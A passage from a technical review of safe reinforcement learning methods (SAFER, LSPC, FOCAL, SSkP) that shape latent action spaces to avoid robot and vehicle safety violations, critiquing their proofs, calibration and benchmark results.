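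The second premise is that training has reached the optimum of the contrastive objective, so that every safe action is much likelier than every unsafe one:

log p(a | s, c) ≫ log p(a⁻ | s, c)

for all safe a and unsafe a⁻, in every state and for every c. This is a great deal to assume, quite apart from the objective's lack of an optimum. Training raises the likelihood only of safe actions from successful runs. Lifting the arm away from the container is perfectly safe, but it may be rare in successful recordings and so have low likelihood.

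Safe and unsafe actions are also hard to separate near the boundary between them, because the density of a Real NVP flow normally varies smoothly from one action to the next. If moving the gripper 10 millimetres is safe and moving it any further touches the wall, then 9.99 and 10.01 millimetres have almost the same density. At best, the density at the boundary is the dividing line, with every safe action above it, some only slightly, and every unsafe action below it.

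If we grant both premises, with "likelier" in place of "much likelier", the proof goes as follows. The latent distribution is a standard normal, so density falls with distance from the centre. Safe actions have higher density than unsafe ones. Since the flow is invertible, each action has exactly one latent vector, so the vectors for unsafe actions must lie further from the centre than those for safe actions. Some finite η then separates the two groups.

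### The effect of local stretching

The step from "less likely" to "further from the centre" is invalid, because the two statements are about different densities. The density of an action includes the flow's correction for stretching, and the density of its latent vector does not. In one dimension,

p(a) = φ(z) / | f′(z) |,

where φ is the standard normal density and f′(z) is the slope of the flow.

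Suppose a safe action is at z = 1.5, where the slope is 0.1, and an unsafe one is at z = 0.5, where the slope is 2. The normal density at 1.5 is about 0.130, so the safe action has density 0.130 / 0.1 = 1.30. The normal density at 0.5 is about 0.352, so the unsafe action has density 0.352 / 2 = 0.18. The safe action is about seven times as likely, as the second premise requires, but a bound of 1 excludes it and allows the unsafe action.

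The following example specifies a whole flow and describes a common situation. A gripper has to pass a post, and half the recordings go round it on the left and half on the right. The action is the gripper's sideways position. In one dimension, a flow sends the middle of the latent space to the middle of the action distribution, which is where the post stands. To keep that region improbable, the flow stretches a narrow band of latent values across it. In this example, the flow's slope is 10 between z = −0.1 and z = 0.1, the band that covers the post, and 0.5 everywhere else. Actions that hit the post then have a density of at most 0.04. The density jumps to about 0.79 on either side of the post and is still above 0.04 at z = −2.4 and z = 2.4, where we can let two walls begin.

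In this example, every safe action is more likely than every unsafe one, and a safe action always exists. But the centre of the latent space decodes to a collision, so every bound, however small, contains unsafe actions. The example uses a jump in slope for simplicity, and the proposition still fails if the jump is smoothed out.

The example illustrates a well-established general fact. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that an invertible change of coordinates can reverse the order of two points by density, even in one dimension and with an exactly correct density model. One construction in the paper gives each point any chosen density in the new coordinates. Another makes the density uniform, so it no longer distinguishes between points. SAFER's training compares actions by their density in action coordinates, while its bound compares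 them by their position in latent coordinates, so the two rankings need not agree.

They would agree if the stretching were the same everywhere. Kim and colleagues divide flows into those with a fixed volume term and those whose volume term varies with the input. Real NVP is of the second kind. Nalisnick and colleagues built flows of the first kind, whose layers can shift values but cannot rescale them by different amounts for different inputs. With such a flow, and for a given state and c, a less likely action is further from the centre. This makes the flow less flexible. In one dimension it can only shift and scale a bell curve, so it could not represent two routes round a post, though the restriction is milder in several dimensions. Another option would be to reject actions by their full density, including the stretching term. That would match the second premise exactly, but the high-level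 policy would need some way of choosing again after a rejection.

The contrastive objective may even widen the gap. It includes the full log-density of each unsafe action, which training can lower either by moving the action's latent vector outwards or by stretching the space around it. Both improve the objective equally, but only moving the vector helps the bound.

A smaller mismatch between the proof and the fitting procedure is the shape of the bound. The proof uses the distance of z from the centre, while the fitting procedure limits each component separately, so the permitted region is a box. The thresholds in the held-out test imply that z has five dimensions. In that case, a box with η = 1 admits a vector whose components are all 0.99 but excludes one whose first component is 1.01 and whose others are zero, although the excluded vector has about seven times the latent density. This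 does not invalidate the proposition, since any ball around the centre contains a smaller box, but it makes the fitted bound a cruder filter than the argument suggests.

The fitting procedure does not use the proposition. It locates the labelled unsafe actions in the latent space, and in the example of the post it would find them at the centre and rightly produce no bound. SAFER therefore gives users an estimate that is only as good as the labelled data's coverage, not a proof of safety. The guarantee would not have applied to the agents in the main experiment anyway, because Slack and colleagues deliberately chose a bound that lets in some unsafe actions.

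### Results on six grasping tasks

For evaluation, Slack and colleagues chose six of the more complex of their 40 simulated grasping tasks. On each, they trained a high-level policy for 50,000 steps, a short budget meant to test the skills more than the learning algorithm. SAFER's bound had a ceiling of 15 percent. Four other methods ran on the same tasks:

- Soft actor-critic (SAC) learned from scratch, choosing raw commands.
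- PARROT used a decoder trained only on safe steps from successful runs.
- Contextual PARROT added the safety variable to PARROT but had no unsafe examples in its training, so it amounts to SAFER without the contrastive loss.
- Prior-Explore took 90 percent of its actions from random draws through SAFER's decoder and the rest from a SAC agent that learned from the results.

The six tasks may have contributed recordings to the decoder's training. In one version of the paper, Slack and colleagues collect data from "all these tasks" before choosing the six. The other version says only "these tasks", which leaves the point unclear. Neither version says that the six were held out. The safest reading is that the decoder had already learned from these containers and objects, and only the high-level policy had not. On that reading, the experiment tests faster learning on familiar tasks, not transfer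 to unfamiliar ones. PARROT's original evaluation was stricter in this respect because it used objects absent from the data.

The mean success rates, in percent, were as follows.

| Task | SAC | PARROT | Contextual PARROT | Prior-Explore | SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 21.0 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 24.2 | 1.5 | 87.4 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 25.7 | 27.0 | 3.0 | 89.3 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 16.1 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 28.1 |
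| 5 | 0.0 | 33.9 | 7.3 | 1.1 | 54.4 |
| 6 | 2.3 | 6.3 | 12.0 | 1.0 | 83.3 |

The next table gives the number of violations in 50,000 steps, as a mean and a standard deviation.

| Task | SAC | PARROT | Contextual PARROT | Prior-Explore | SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,045 ± 236 | 6,332 ± 3,026 | 5,929 ± 2,964 | 6,203 ± 551 | 610 ± 184 |
| 2 | 876 ± 117 | 307 ± 291 | 1,576 ± 1,208 | 2,240 ± 634 | 51 ± 61 |
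| 3 | 1,055 ± 216 | 13 ± 21 | 1,039 ± 777 | 2,867 ± 853 | 10 ± 14 |
| 4 | 2,736 ± 147 | 541 ± 461 | 5,056 ± 1,778 | 4,525 ± 826 | 455 ± 470 |
| 5 | 2,188 ± 405 | 2,414 ± 314 | 2,796 ± 624 | 4,669 ± 542 | 1,707 ± 292 |
| 6 | 756 ± 293 | 932 ± 844 | 2,085 ± 1,951 | 2,596 ± 703 | 7 ± 9 |

SAFER has the highest success rate and the fewest mean violations on all six tasks. The gain in success is more striking than the reduction in violations. On task 6, SAFER succeeds 83.3 percent of the time, and no other method exceeds 12 percent. SAFER is still far from solving tasks 1 and 4.

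The spreads reported with the success rates never exceed 0.3. They are probably fractions, so 0.2 means 20 percentage points. If they were percentage points, repeated runs would have had almost identical success rates, which is hard to believe when the violation counts from the same runs vary so much. If they are fractions, SAFER's lead over PARROT on task 4 (28.1 versus 16.1 percent) is well within the variation between runs.

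SAFER has clearly fewer safety violations than PARROT on tasks 1, 5 and 6. On task 2 its mean is a sixth of PARROT's, but the ranges of one standard deviation overlap. The difference is negligible on task 3, where both methods average about a dozen violations, and on task 4 SAFER's lead of 86 is much smaller than either method's spread. The six means add up to about 2,840 violations for SAFER and 10,540 for PARROT, and task 1 accounts for roughly three-quarters of the difference.

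PARROT had more violations than SAC, which learned from scratch, on tasks 1, 5 and 6, although the gap is larger than the spread only on task 1. This may be partly because SAC was so bad at the tasks: an arm that rarely reaches into the container has fewer chances to touch its walls than one that reaches for the object straight away. Low violation counts are therefore most informative alongside high success, and SAFER has both on tasks 2, 3 and 6. On task 5, SAFER's policy succeeded about half the time and averaged 1,707 violations, not clearly fewer than SAC's 2,188.

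Contextual PARROT had a higher success rate than PARROT on four tasks, but on task 4 it almost never succeeded and touched the container on about a tenth of all steps. SAFER's advantage must therefore come mainly from the unsafe recordings. The table doesn't include PARROT with a fitted bound or SAFER without one, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the contrastive training and how much from the bound.

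Slack and colleagues suggest that discouraging unsafe behaviour also narrows the space of useful behaviour and so speeds up learning. This is plausible, since a gripper that knocks the wall may also lose the object. It is equally possible that much of the speedup came from the bound, which gave the policy a smaller space to search and would help with or without safety labels.

SAFER's decoder alone evidently did not make the arm safe. Prior-Explore used that decoder for nine in ten of its actions, yet it committed about eight times as many violations as SAFER, and more than SAC on every task. SAFER's high-level policy learned to choose good latent vectors, whereas most of Prior-Explore's were random throughout training. The other tenth of Prior-Explore's actions were raw commands from a SAC agent, which the decoder did not restrain, and these may have added to the violations.

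Slack and colleagues did not compare SAFER with established safe reinforcement learning methods, because those need a safety signal during practice, which SAFER's setting lacks. The experiment therefore shows that SAFER uses its labels better than methods that use them only to filter data or not at all. It does not show how SAFER compares with an agent that learns from its own violations.

### Calibration under random draws

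To check the fitted bounds, Slack and colleagues computed η for ceilings of 0, 15, 30 and 45 percent. For each ceiling, they drew random actions from SAFER on the six evaluation tasks and measured the percentage of unsafe steps in every run. They report that the percentages stayed below the ceilings and call the bounds well calibrated.

A prediction of 15 percent is normally called calibrated if it comes true about 15 percent of the time. The test here is one-sided, so a bound that was far too cautious would also pass. The 15 percent ceiling may also have been easy to meet. Prior-Explore, which is described without any mention of a bound, had violations on 4.5 to 12.4 percent of its steps, depending on the task. If it had no bound, random draws from the decoder already averaged less than 15 percent unsafe on every task, and passing the test doesn't show much about what the bound contributed.

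The larger limitation is that a trained policy does not sample at random. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy* states that a frozen generator reproduces the behaviour in its data only when its input noise follows the distribution used in training.

*Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* shows how much the choice of latent vectors can matter. In one experiment, a real robot arm had to pick up a cube and put it in a bowl. Its frozen policy succeeded in 2 of 10 trials with random noise as the latent vector, and in 9 of 10 after reinforcement learning over the noise alone. If the choice of latent vectors can change the success rate that much, it can also raise or lower the violation rate.

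Even if only 15 percent of the actions inside a bound are unsafe, a policy could choose those actions every time. SAFER's policies had much lower violation rates, which, averaged over training, ranged from 0.014 percent of steps on task 6 to 3.4 percent on task 5. Touching the container probably brings little or no benefit in these tasks, so the reward did not strongly favor unsafe actions. A task in which the quickest route runs along the container wall would be a harder test.

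### How tight the bound should be

Slack and colleagues varied the bound on task 5 and recorded success and violations at the end of training. A bound of about 15 percent gave the best balance. Much tighter bounds reduced success because the policy no longer had enough freedom to solve the task. They also reduced violations, since an arm that never gets into the container seldom touches it. The proposition guarantees zero violations for some sufficiently small η, but on this task the smallest bounds left the agent unable to complete the task.

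A ceiling of 15 percent is high for a safety measure. If an agent had a 15 percent chance of a violation at each step, independent of the other steps, it would complete ten steps without one about 20 percent of the time (0.85¹⁰). Over 25 steps, the length of the trajectories in PARROT's dataset, it would do so less than 2 percent of the time. At the 3.4 percent that SAFER averaged on task 5, it would complete ten steps without a violation about 71 percent of the time. Real violations tend to cluster, since an arm that has started to scrape a wall often keeps scraping it, so more runs would be free of violations than these figures suggest.

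The best setting may well differ from task to task. *PLAS* (2020), an offline method with a similar limit on its latent vectors, reports a comparable sweep over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 on simulated walking and running robots. The trade-off was the same, with larger limits risking actions unlike the data and smaller ones restricting the choice of actions. A limit of 2 worked well in most cases, but 0.5 was best on two of the datasets. The sweep measured task performance, not safety, and averaged only three runs per setting, but it is still a reason to be cautious about the limit that Slack and colleagues examined on one task and applied to six.

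Task 5 was also one of the six evaluation tasks, so its result in the table is not independent of the choice of bound. Repeating the sweep on a new robot would mean training an agent at each setting, including settings that turn out to be too loose, and counting its violations. This takes only computing time in simulation, but on a physical robot it would require the safety signal that SAFER is designed to do without, and it would cause some of the collisions the bound is meant to prevent.

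## Shaping latent actions by expected future cost

SAFER's labels mark the step at which the arm touches the container. A slow arm can usually stop within a short distance, so the contact comes soon after the action that caused it. A car takes much longer to stop, so the action that makes a collision unavoidable may come more than a second before the impact.

### A braking car

*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) studies a simulated car approaching a fixed obstacle. The car can brake at up to 10 m/s², so at a speed of v m/s it needs at least v²/20 metres to stop. At 20 m/s, it needs 20 metres.

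Suppose the obstacle is 21 metres away. If the driver brakes fully now, the car stops with a metre to spare. If the driver waits a tenth of a second, the car covers 2 metres and has 19 left, one less than it needs to stop. Even with full braking from then on, it hits the obstacle about 1.6 seconds later, at about 4.5 metres per second. At ten decisions per second, the collision comes 16 steps after the decision to wait.

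If a label marks only the step where the violation occurs, it treats waiting to brake as safe. It marks only the last action before impact as unsafe, but that action is full braking, the best one available at that moment. Contrastive training on this label would make full braking near an obstacle less likely. A longer memory of past states, like the window that SAFER uses, would not help, because the error is in the label.

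Checking a fixed number of steps ahead works if the number is large enough. Yang and colleagues gave the car a planner that ruled out collisions only within the next n steps. With small n, the car crashed from some starting points where it could still have stopped in time. With n = 10, or one second of driving, it avoided a crash from almost every starting point where that was possible.

### Cost-to-go and feasibility

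The cost-to-go is the expected sum of future safety costs. For an action a in state s,

Q_c(s, a) = E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where the first step is (s, a) and a given policy chooses every later action. V_c(s) is the same sum when the policy also chooses the first action. If a collision costs 1 and ends the run, and γ is 0.99, waiting at 21 metres has a cost-to-go of 0.99¹⁶, or about 0.85, even if the driver brakes fully afterwards. Braking at once has a cost-to-go of zero.

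These figures depend on what the driver does next. If the driver never brakes again, both actions end in a crash and have a high cost-to-go. Feasibility does not depend on the driver's later choices, because a state is feasible if at least one policy can avoid every future violation. For the car, Yang and colleagues derive the function v²/20 − d, where d is the distance to the obstacle. A state is feasible when this function is zero or less. Its value is −1 at 21 metres and +1 at 19.

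Cost-to-go adds up future violations, which feasibility does not count. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) connects the two by comparing a remaining budget with the lowest cost-to-go that any policy could achieve. When the budget is zero, this comparison tests feasibility.

Most tasks have no formula like the car's, so the system has to learn these quantities from recordings. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) provides the DSRL datasets for this purpose, which record the observation, action, reward and cost at every step. The cost need only mark the collision itself, because the learning algorithm propagates it back to the steps that led to the collision.

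### LSPC: imitating low-cost actions more strongly

In *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024) use cost-to-go to decide how strongly a variational autoencoder should imitate each recorded action. They call the method Latent Safety-Prioritized Constraints (LSPC).

It starts with a cost critic, a pair of networks that estimate Q_c and V_c. For each recorded step with cost c and next state s′, training moves Q_c(s, a) towards c + γV_c(s′). The collision first raises the estimate for the step just before it, then for the one before that, and eventually for the step where the driver waited.

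Training fits V_c to the Q_c values of recorded actions only, so it never requires a cost estimate for an action that isn't in the data. The squared error has a weight of 0.7 where V_c is above Q_c and 0.3 where it is below, which pulls V_c towards the values of lower-cost actions. Koirala and colleagues describe this asymmetry as a guard against underestimating cost, but the formula they give has the opposite effect. They do guard against underestimation by training two copies of Q_c and using the higher estimate. Because of the asymmetry, the critic estimates future cost on the assumption that later actions will resemble the fairly careful behaviour in the data. The estimate is too low if the final policy, which is optimised for reward, takes riskier actions later.

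The autoencoder's usual objective, reconstruction minus the KL penalty, then gets a weight for each recorded action:

w(s, a) = exp( λ( V_c(s) − Q_c(s, a) ) ),

with λ = 2 and a cap of 200. Suppose V_c is 0.5 for the car at 21 metres. Braking, with a cost-to-go of 0, has weight exp(1), or about 2.7. Waiting, at 0.85, has weight exp(−0.7), or about 0.5. So each recorded instance of braking counts about 5.5 times as much as one of waiting.

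That may not be enough. If 90 percent of the recorded drivers waited and 10 percent braked, a decoder that fitted the weighted data perfectly would brake only 38 percent of the time. The effect also depends on the units of cost. If waiting led to a total cost of 5 instead of 0.85, the ratio would be exp(10), about 22,000, and the decoder would almost never wait. In their driving experiments, Koirala and colleagues added a cruder rule that sets the weight to zero when the cost value is above 0.02, which removes actions like waiting altogether.

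SAFER subtracts the log-likelihood of unsafe actions, so training directly makes them less likely. LSPC's weights are never negative, so a costly action becomes less likely only because other actions get larger weights. LSPC therefore avoids the main cause of SAFER's instability, since nothing in its objective improves without limit as an action becomes less likely. The drawback is that LSPC has no term that penalises the decoder for producing dangerous actions. If the safe recordings pass a post on the left and on the right, a smooth decoder may also produce the path between them, which leads into the post.

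### The reward encoder and its range

A second encoder is LSPC's high-level policy above the frozen decoder. Training weights each recorded action by exp(2(Q_r − V_r)), where Q_r and V_r estimate future reward, so the encoder learns to choose latent vectors that decode to rewarding actions. A tanh function limits each component of the vector to between −ε and ε. Koirala and colleagues set ε by hand, to 0.25 on most tasks and 0.6 on seven of the eight tasks from one simulator, whereas SAFER fits its single fixed bound to labelled data. They call the reward-driven policy LSPC-O and also test LSPC-S, which draws latent vectors at random from the restricted range.

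They describe this range as the high-probability region of the prior. The density is highest there, but the range contains almost none of the probability because the latent space has 32 dimensions. A standard normal draw falls between −0.25 and 0.25 about 20 percent of the time, so the chance that all 32 components do is less than one in 10²². The decoder was therefore trained on hardly any vectors like these. This may do little harm, since a decoder can ignore components that carry no information, but it makes the evidence for the range's safety experimental.

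To test whether the safety objective belongs in the decoder, Koirala and colleagues swapped the roles on a simulated running robot, so that the autoencoder learned to imitate rewarding actions and the second encoder was trained to reduce cost. With a narrow range, the second encoder had difficulty finding safer actions. A wider range lowered the cost somewhat, but also lowered the reward. Finding reward among safe actions seems easier than finding safety among rewarding ones, at least on the one task they tried.

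The decoder was safe when latent actions were drawn at random, but sometimes unsafe when the reward-driven policy chose them. On two tasks, LSPC-S stayed within the cost limit with λ at 1, 2 or 4. With a smaller λ, LSPC-O earned more reward but had higher costs and was sometimes unsafe. Koirala and colleagues suggest that the second encoder exploits errors in the decoder. SAFER's calibration test used only random draws, so it could not have detected this problem.

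### What the theory guarantees

Koirala and colleagues prove that LSPC's loss of return, compared with the best policy, is at most

( 2R / (1 − γ)² ) · ( √(ε₁/2) + √(ε₂/2) ).

R is the largest reward per step. ε₁ is an upper limit on the KL divergence between the learned policy and the safe policy that the autoencoder represents, and ε₂ is an upper limit on the KL divergence between that safe policy and the best one. Koirala and colleagues assume these limits and do not measure the divergences.

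With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and both divergences at 0.01, the first factor is 20,000 and the second about 0.141, so the bound is about 2,828. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can have a return above 100, so the bound is 28 times the largest possible loss. Both divergences would have to be under 0.0000125 for the bound to drop below 100. The bound on how far the cost can exceed its limit has the same form, and with a maximum cost of 1 per step it is just as uninformative.

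Two further theorems state that both gaps vanish as the dataset grows, but their proof has a flaw concerning coverage. It replaces an error averaged over the states that the best policy visits with an average over the recorded states. The proof's reason is that the ratio between the two state distributions averages 1, which does not justify this step. Suppose the best policy spends all its time in a tenth of the recorded states, and the learned policy has an error of 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The average error over the states the best policy visits is 1, but the average over the recorded states is 0.1. More data of the same kind would not remove this discrepancy.

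### FOCAL: a hazard critic

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) introduces FOCAL (Feasibility-Optimized Conditional Actor Learning), a successor to LSPC. FOCAL builds on LSPC's code but is based on feasibility instead of cost-to-go.

Its hazard critic starts from a function h(s), which is −1 in a state without cost and 25 in a state with cost. Training moves the estimate Q_h(s, a) towards

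(1 − γ) h(s) + γ max( h(s), V_h(s′) ).

Cost-to-go is the maximum of future costs rather than their sum, so the estimate reflects the worst future state. V_h(s) approximates the lowest Q_h among the actions recorded in state s, and FOCAL treats s as feasible when V_h(s) is zero or less.

If a violation is certain to occur k steps later, the formula gives 26 · 0.99ᵏ − 1. For the car at 19 metres with full braking, k is 16 and the value is about 21. The value falls below zero once k exceeds 324, so the critic classifies a state as feasible if its unavoidable violation is far enough away. The value also measures severity poorly. Without braking, the same car would crash after ten steps at full speed, and the value would be 22.5. Since h is 25 for both a light bump and a fatal crash, this small difference comes entirely from the delay.

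FOCAL's decoder has different objectives in feasible and infeasible states. When the critic classifies both the state and the recorded action as feasible, training minimises

‖a − â‖² − λ_r Q_r(s, â),

where â is the decoder's reconstruction of the recorded action a. The first term keeps the reconstruction close to the recording, and the second moves it towards higher reward. When both are infeasible, the second term becomes + λ_h Q_h(s, â), which moves the action towards lower hazard. FOCAL drops any step that pairs a feasible state with an infeasible action, such as waiting at 21 metres. It also drops steps on which the two estimates contradict each other, which on one task made up less than 5 percent of the data. The KL penalty applies to all the remaining steps.

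The dropped actions still affect behaviour, because the hazard critic is trained on them and FOCAL uses that critic when it acts. FOCAL is therefore a partial alternative to contrastive training, but it stores information about unsafe actions in a separate network instead of in the decoder.

Keswani and colleagues replaced LSPC's exponential weights because they magnify the critic's errors. By their formula, if λ is 2 and the error in the estimated advantage has a standard deviation of 1, an uncapped weight has a standard deviation about seven times its mean. A few steps with large errors can then dominate an update. In FOCAL, the variance of the update grows only linearly with the variance of the critic's error. When the researchers used capped exponential weights in FOCAL instead, the cost fluctuated more during training on both tasks they tried and exceeded the limit at several points.

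### A latent range that narrows near danger

FOCAL has no second encoder. At each step it draws 16 latent vectors from a normal distribution and decodes them into candidate actions. It discards every candidate with a positive Q_h and carries out the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. If none remains, it carries out the candidate with the lowest Q_h.

The spread of the distribution equals −V_h(s), clipped to between 0.1 and 1, so the candidates cluster near the centre of the latent space when the critic estimates danger. This addresses a weakness of SAFER's bound, which has the same width high above the container as deep inside it.

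In a predictable environment, however, an exact critic would give every feasible state a value of exactly −1, whether the car had one metre to spare or a hundred, so the narrowing would not be gradual. Intermediate values come from chance, very distant violations, and the critic's approximations and errors. They are common in practice. Half of the states that a simulated hopping robot visited had an intermediate spread, while 39 percent had the minimum and 11 percent the maximum.

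Keswani and colleagues compared the varying range with three fixed spreads on four tasks, using 16 candidates and the same filter each time. Each cell shows the normalised return followed by the normalised cost. A cost above 1 is over the limit.

| Spread | AntVelocity | CarGoal1 | CarRun | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1.0 | 0.76 / 0.00 | 0.62 / 1.63 | 0.82 / 0.00 | 0.56 / 0.80 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.77 / 0.00 | 0.62 / 1.36 | 0.82 / 0.00 | 0.56 / 1.26 |
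| Fixed at 0.1 | 0.74 / 0.00 | 0.59 / 1.43 | 0.75 / 0.00 | 0.58 / 1.33 |
| Varying | 0.81 / 0.00 | 0.61 / 0.80 | 0.83 / 0.00 | 0.58 / 0.58 |

Only the varying range met the limit on all four tasks. On AntVelocity and CarRun every setting had zero cost, so the evidence about safety comes from CarGoal1 and DroneRun. Costs on those two tasks vary considerably between training runs, with standard deviations of 0.33 and 0.38 in the main results, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

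The DroneRun costs are also evidence against the assumption that the centre of the latent space is the safest part. Of the three fixed spreads, the narrowest had the highest cost (1.33) and the widest had the lowest (0.80). This may be because candidates drawn from a narrow range are nearly identical, so the filter has little to choose from.

The filter's reliability depends on how accurately the critic classifies actions. Keswani and colleagues examined steps that preceded a violation later in the same episode and found that the critic had classified the chosen action as feasible on 12.5 percent of these steps in one task, 22.1 percent in another and 25.7 percent in a third. They therefore do not claim that FOCAL guarantees safety in every state.

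FOCAL is fast, though. A simulated walking robot using it completed 1,000 steps in 1.43 seconds, including simulation time. FISOR, a 2024 method that combines a hazard critic with a diffusion policy, took about 18 seconds because it refines each action in several stages. On the same hardware, FISOR would be too slow for a physical robot that had to choose an action every 10 milliseconds.

### Results on the DSRL benchmark

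DSRL covers three families of simulated tasks. In Safety-Gymnasium, robots navigate around hazards or run under a speed limit. Bullet-Safety-Gym has shorter running and circling tasks, and MetaDrive has roads with traffic. The benchmark divides the average cost per episode by a cost limit, so a score of 1 or less passes.

In Koirala and colleagues' own tests, LSPC-O had average normalised costs of 0.27 on Safety-Gymnasium, 0.20 on Bullet-Safety-Gym and 0.29 on MetaDrive, all far below the limit. When Keswani and colleagues reran LSPC, the averages were 1.29, 0.32 and 1.22.

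Much of the difference comes from the cost limits. Koirala and colleagues followed the standard protocol, which averages the scores over limits of 10, 20 and 40, or 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium. Keswani and colleagues used a single limit of 5, or 10 for Safety-Gymnasium. LSPC's training does not use the limit. If we assume the same policy was scored at every limit, we can convert the scores back into costs per episode, because averaging over 10, 20 and 40 amounts to dividing the cost by about 17.

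The table does this for the two families in which all the experiments used the same tasks. It includes a third set of results, from Brahmanage and Kumar, who reran LSPC under the standard protocol.

| LSPC results from | MetaDrive score | MetaDrive cost per episode | Bullet score | Bullet cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koirala and colleagues | 0.29 | 5.0 | 0.20 | 3.4 |
| Keswani and colleagues | 1.22 | 6.1 | 0.32 | 1.6 |
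| Brahmanage and Kumar | 1.24 | 21.3 | 1.01 | 17.3 |

The first two experiments got similar results on MetaDrive, although one reports a comfortable pass and the other a failure. The difference in their cost limits explains less of the disagreement on Safety-Gymnasium. Over the nine shared tasks, the cost per episode averaged about 7.7 in the original tests and 12.9 in the rerun. Almost two-thirds of that gap comes from CarButton1 alone, where the cost rose from about 4 to 34.

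Brahmanage and Kumar found much higher costs, and the limits can't explain the difference. The cause is unclear, but evidently not every rerun reproduces LSPC's low costs.

FOCAL met the stricter limits on all 26 tasks in Keswani and colleagues' experiments, with average costs of 0.39 on Safety-Gymnasium, 0.17 on Bullet-Safety-Gym and 0.70 on MetaDrive. Its average return was higher than LSPC's on Bullet-Safety-Gym (0.54 against 0.43) but much lower on MetaDrive (0.35 against 0.59). FISOR's average return on MetaDrive was about the same as FOCAL's, at 0.36, and its average cost was lower, at 0.25. The main reason to choose FOCAL over FISOR for the driving tasks is therefore speed. No other group has yet published a rerun of FOCAL, and given LSPC's record, it seems better to wait for one before relying on the exact figures.

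### New roads but no new tasks

In both methods, a latent vector represents a single action, so they learn to choose the next action rather than a longer skill. Both also learn their reward critics from recordings of the same task that the main experiments use for testing. These experiments show that recorded costs can shape a latent space so that a policy finds rewarding actions with few violations, but they do not show that the resulting decoder would help an agent learn a different task.

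Koirala and colleagues ran one test under changed conditions. They trained LSPC on recordings from either the easiest roads with sparse traffic or the hardest roads with dense traffic, then ran the trained policies on MetaDrive's other combinations of road and traffic without retraining. Costs stayed within every limit. The policy from the hard roads earned more reward on easier ones than on its own, while the policy from the easy roads earned less in heavier traffic and on more complex roads. The task was still to reach a destination without crashing, and they transferred the whole policy, including the decoder. In SAFER's setting, a new high-level policy would have to learn a new reward through the old decoder, which neither group tested.

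## Predicting the risk of a skill before running it

SAFER, LSPC and FOCAL all use safety information to train the decoder. *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) introduces Safe Skill Planning (SSkP), which leaves this information out of decoder training and uses it to train a separate network that estimates the risk of running a given skill in a given state. Before each decision, the agent searches for a skill with a low estimated risk.

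### Unsafe pairs and unlabelled pairs

SSkP takes its skill model, including the skill prior, from SPiRL. Each skill lasts H = 10 actions and has a latent vector of ten numbers. The risk predictor P(s, z) estimates the probability that skill z, started in state s, will lead to a violation.

The risk predictor is trained on pairs of a state and a skill. Zhang and Guo mark a pair as unsafe if a violation follows within the next H steps, and leave all other pairs unlabelled. They don't mark the rest as safe because demonstrations by a competent agent contain few violations, and because a decision can be dangerous even if nothing goes wrong within ten steps. The car that waits too long before braking, for example, hits the obstacle 16 steps later.

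### The positive-unlabelled loss

Positive-unlabelled learning trains a classifier on labelled examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture of both. Here the "positive" class is the unsafe one. Let L₀ be the average of −log(1 − P) over a set of pairs, which is the loss if every pair in the set is in fact safe. If a share λ of all pairs is unsafe, L₀ over all pairs is λ times its value on the unsafe pairs plus 1 − λ times its value on the safe ones. Therefore

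(1 − λ) L₀(safe) = L₀(all) − λ L₀(unsafe).

The right-hand side requires no examples known to be safe. SSkP uses the unlabelled pairs in place of "all" and minimises

λ L₁(unsafe) + max( 0, L₀(unlabelled) − λ L₀(unsafe) ),

where L₁ is the average of −log P, the usual loss on unsafe pairs.

Suppose λ is 0.1, and L₀ is 0.30 on the unlabelled pairs and 2.0 on the unsafe ones. The estimated loss on safe pairs is 0.30 − 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.10. (This is already weighted by their share, so the average loss per safe pair is about 0.11.) An L₀ of 2.0 on the unsafe pairs corresponds to a predicted risk of about 0.86. If the predictor raises that risk to 0.98, L₀ on the unsafe pairs rises to 4.0 and the estimate becomes 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10. The true loss on safe pairs can't be negative, so the max replaces the estimate with zero.

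Without this clipping, a flexible network could memorise the few unsafe pairs and lower the estimate without limit, much as SAFER's contrastive objective can improve without limit. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the clipping and demonstrated the problem on handwritten digits, with 100 labelled examples of one class and 59,900 unlabelled digits. Without clipping, the estimated loss went negative while the loss on new digits rose. Clipping gave the lowest loss on new digits of the three methods compared, including ordinary training on 150 labelled digits.

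The formula assumes that the unlabelled set is a fair sample of all pairs, but SSkP removes the pairs labelled unsafe from it. Wang, Wu and colleagues found that this mismatch considerably reduces the accuracy of methods that rely on the assumption (*Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, 2025). If λ is 0.1 and half of the unsafe pairs are labelled, only 5.3 percent of the remaining pairs are unsafe, so the formula subtracts almost twice as much as it should. Zhang and Guo do not report which value of λ they used.

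For SSkP, these errors may matter less than they seem to, because the planner only compares predictions with one another. Given unlimited data and a flexible network, the loss is lowest when

P(s, z) = λ p(s, z | unsafe) / p(s, z | unlabelled),

with a ceiling of 1. A wrong λ changes every prediction by the same factor and leaves their order alone, except where predictions reach the ceiling. Removing the marked pairs from the unlabelled set doesn't change the order either.

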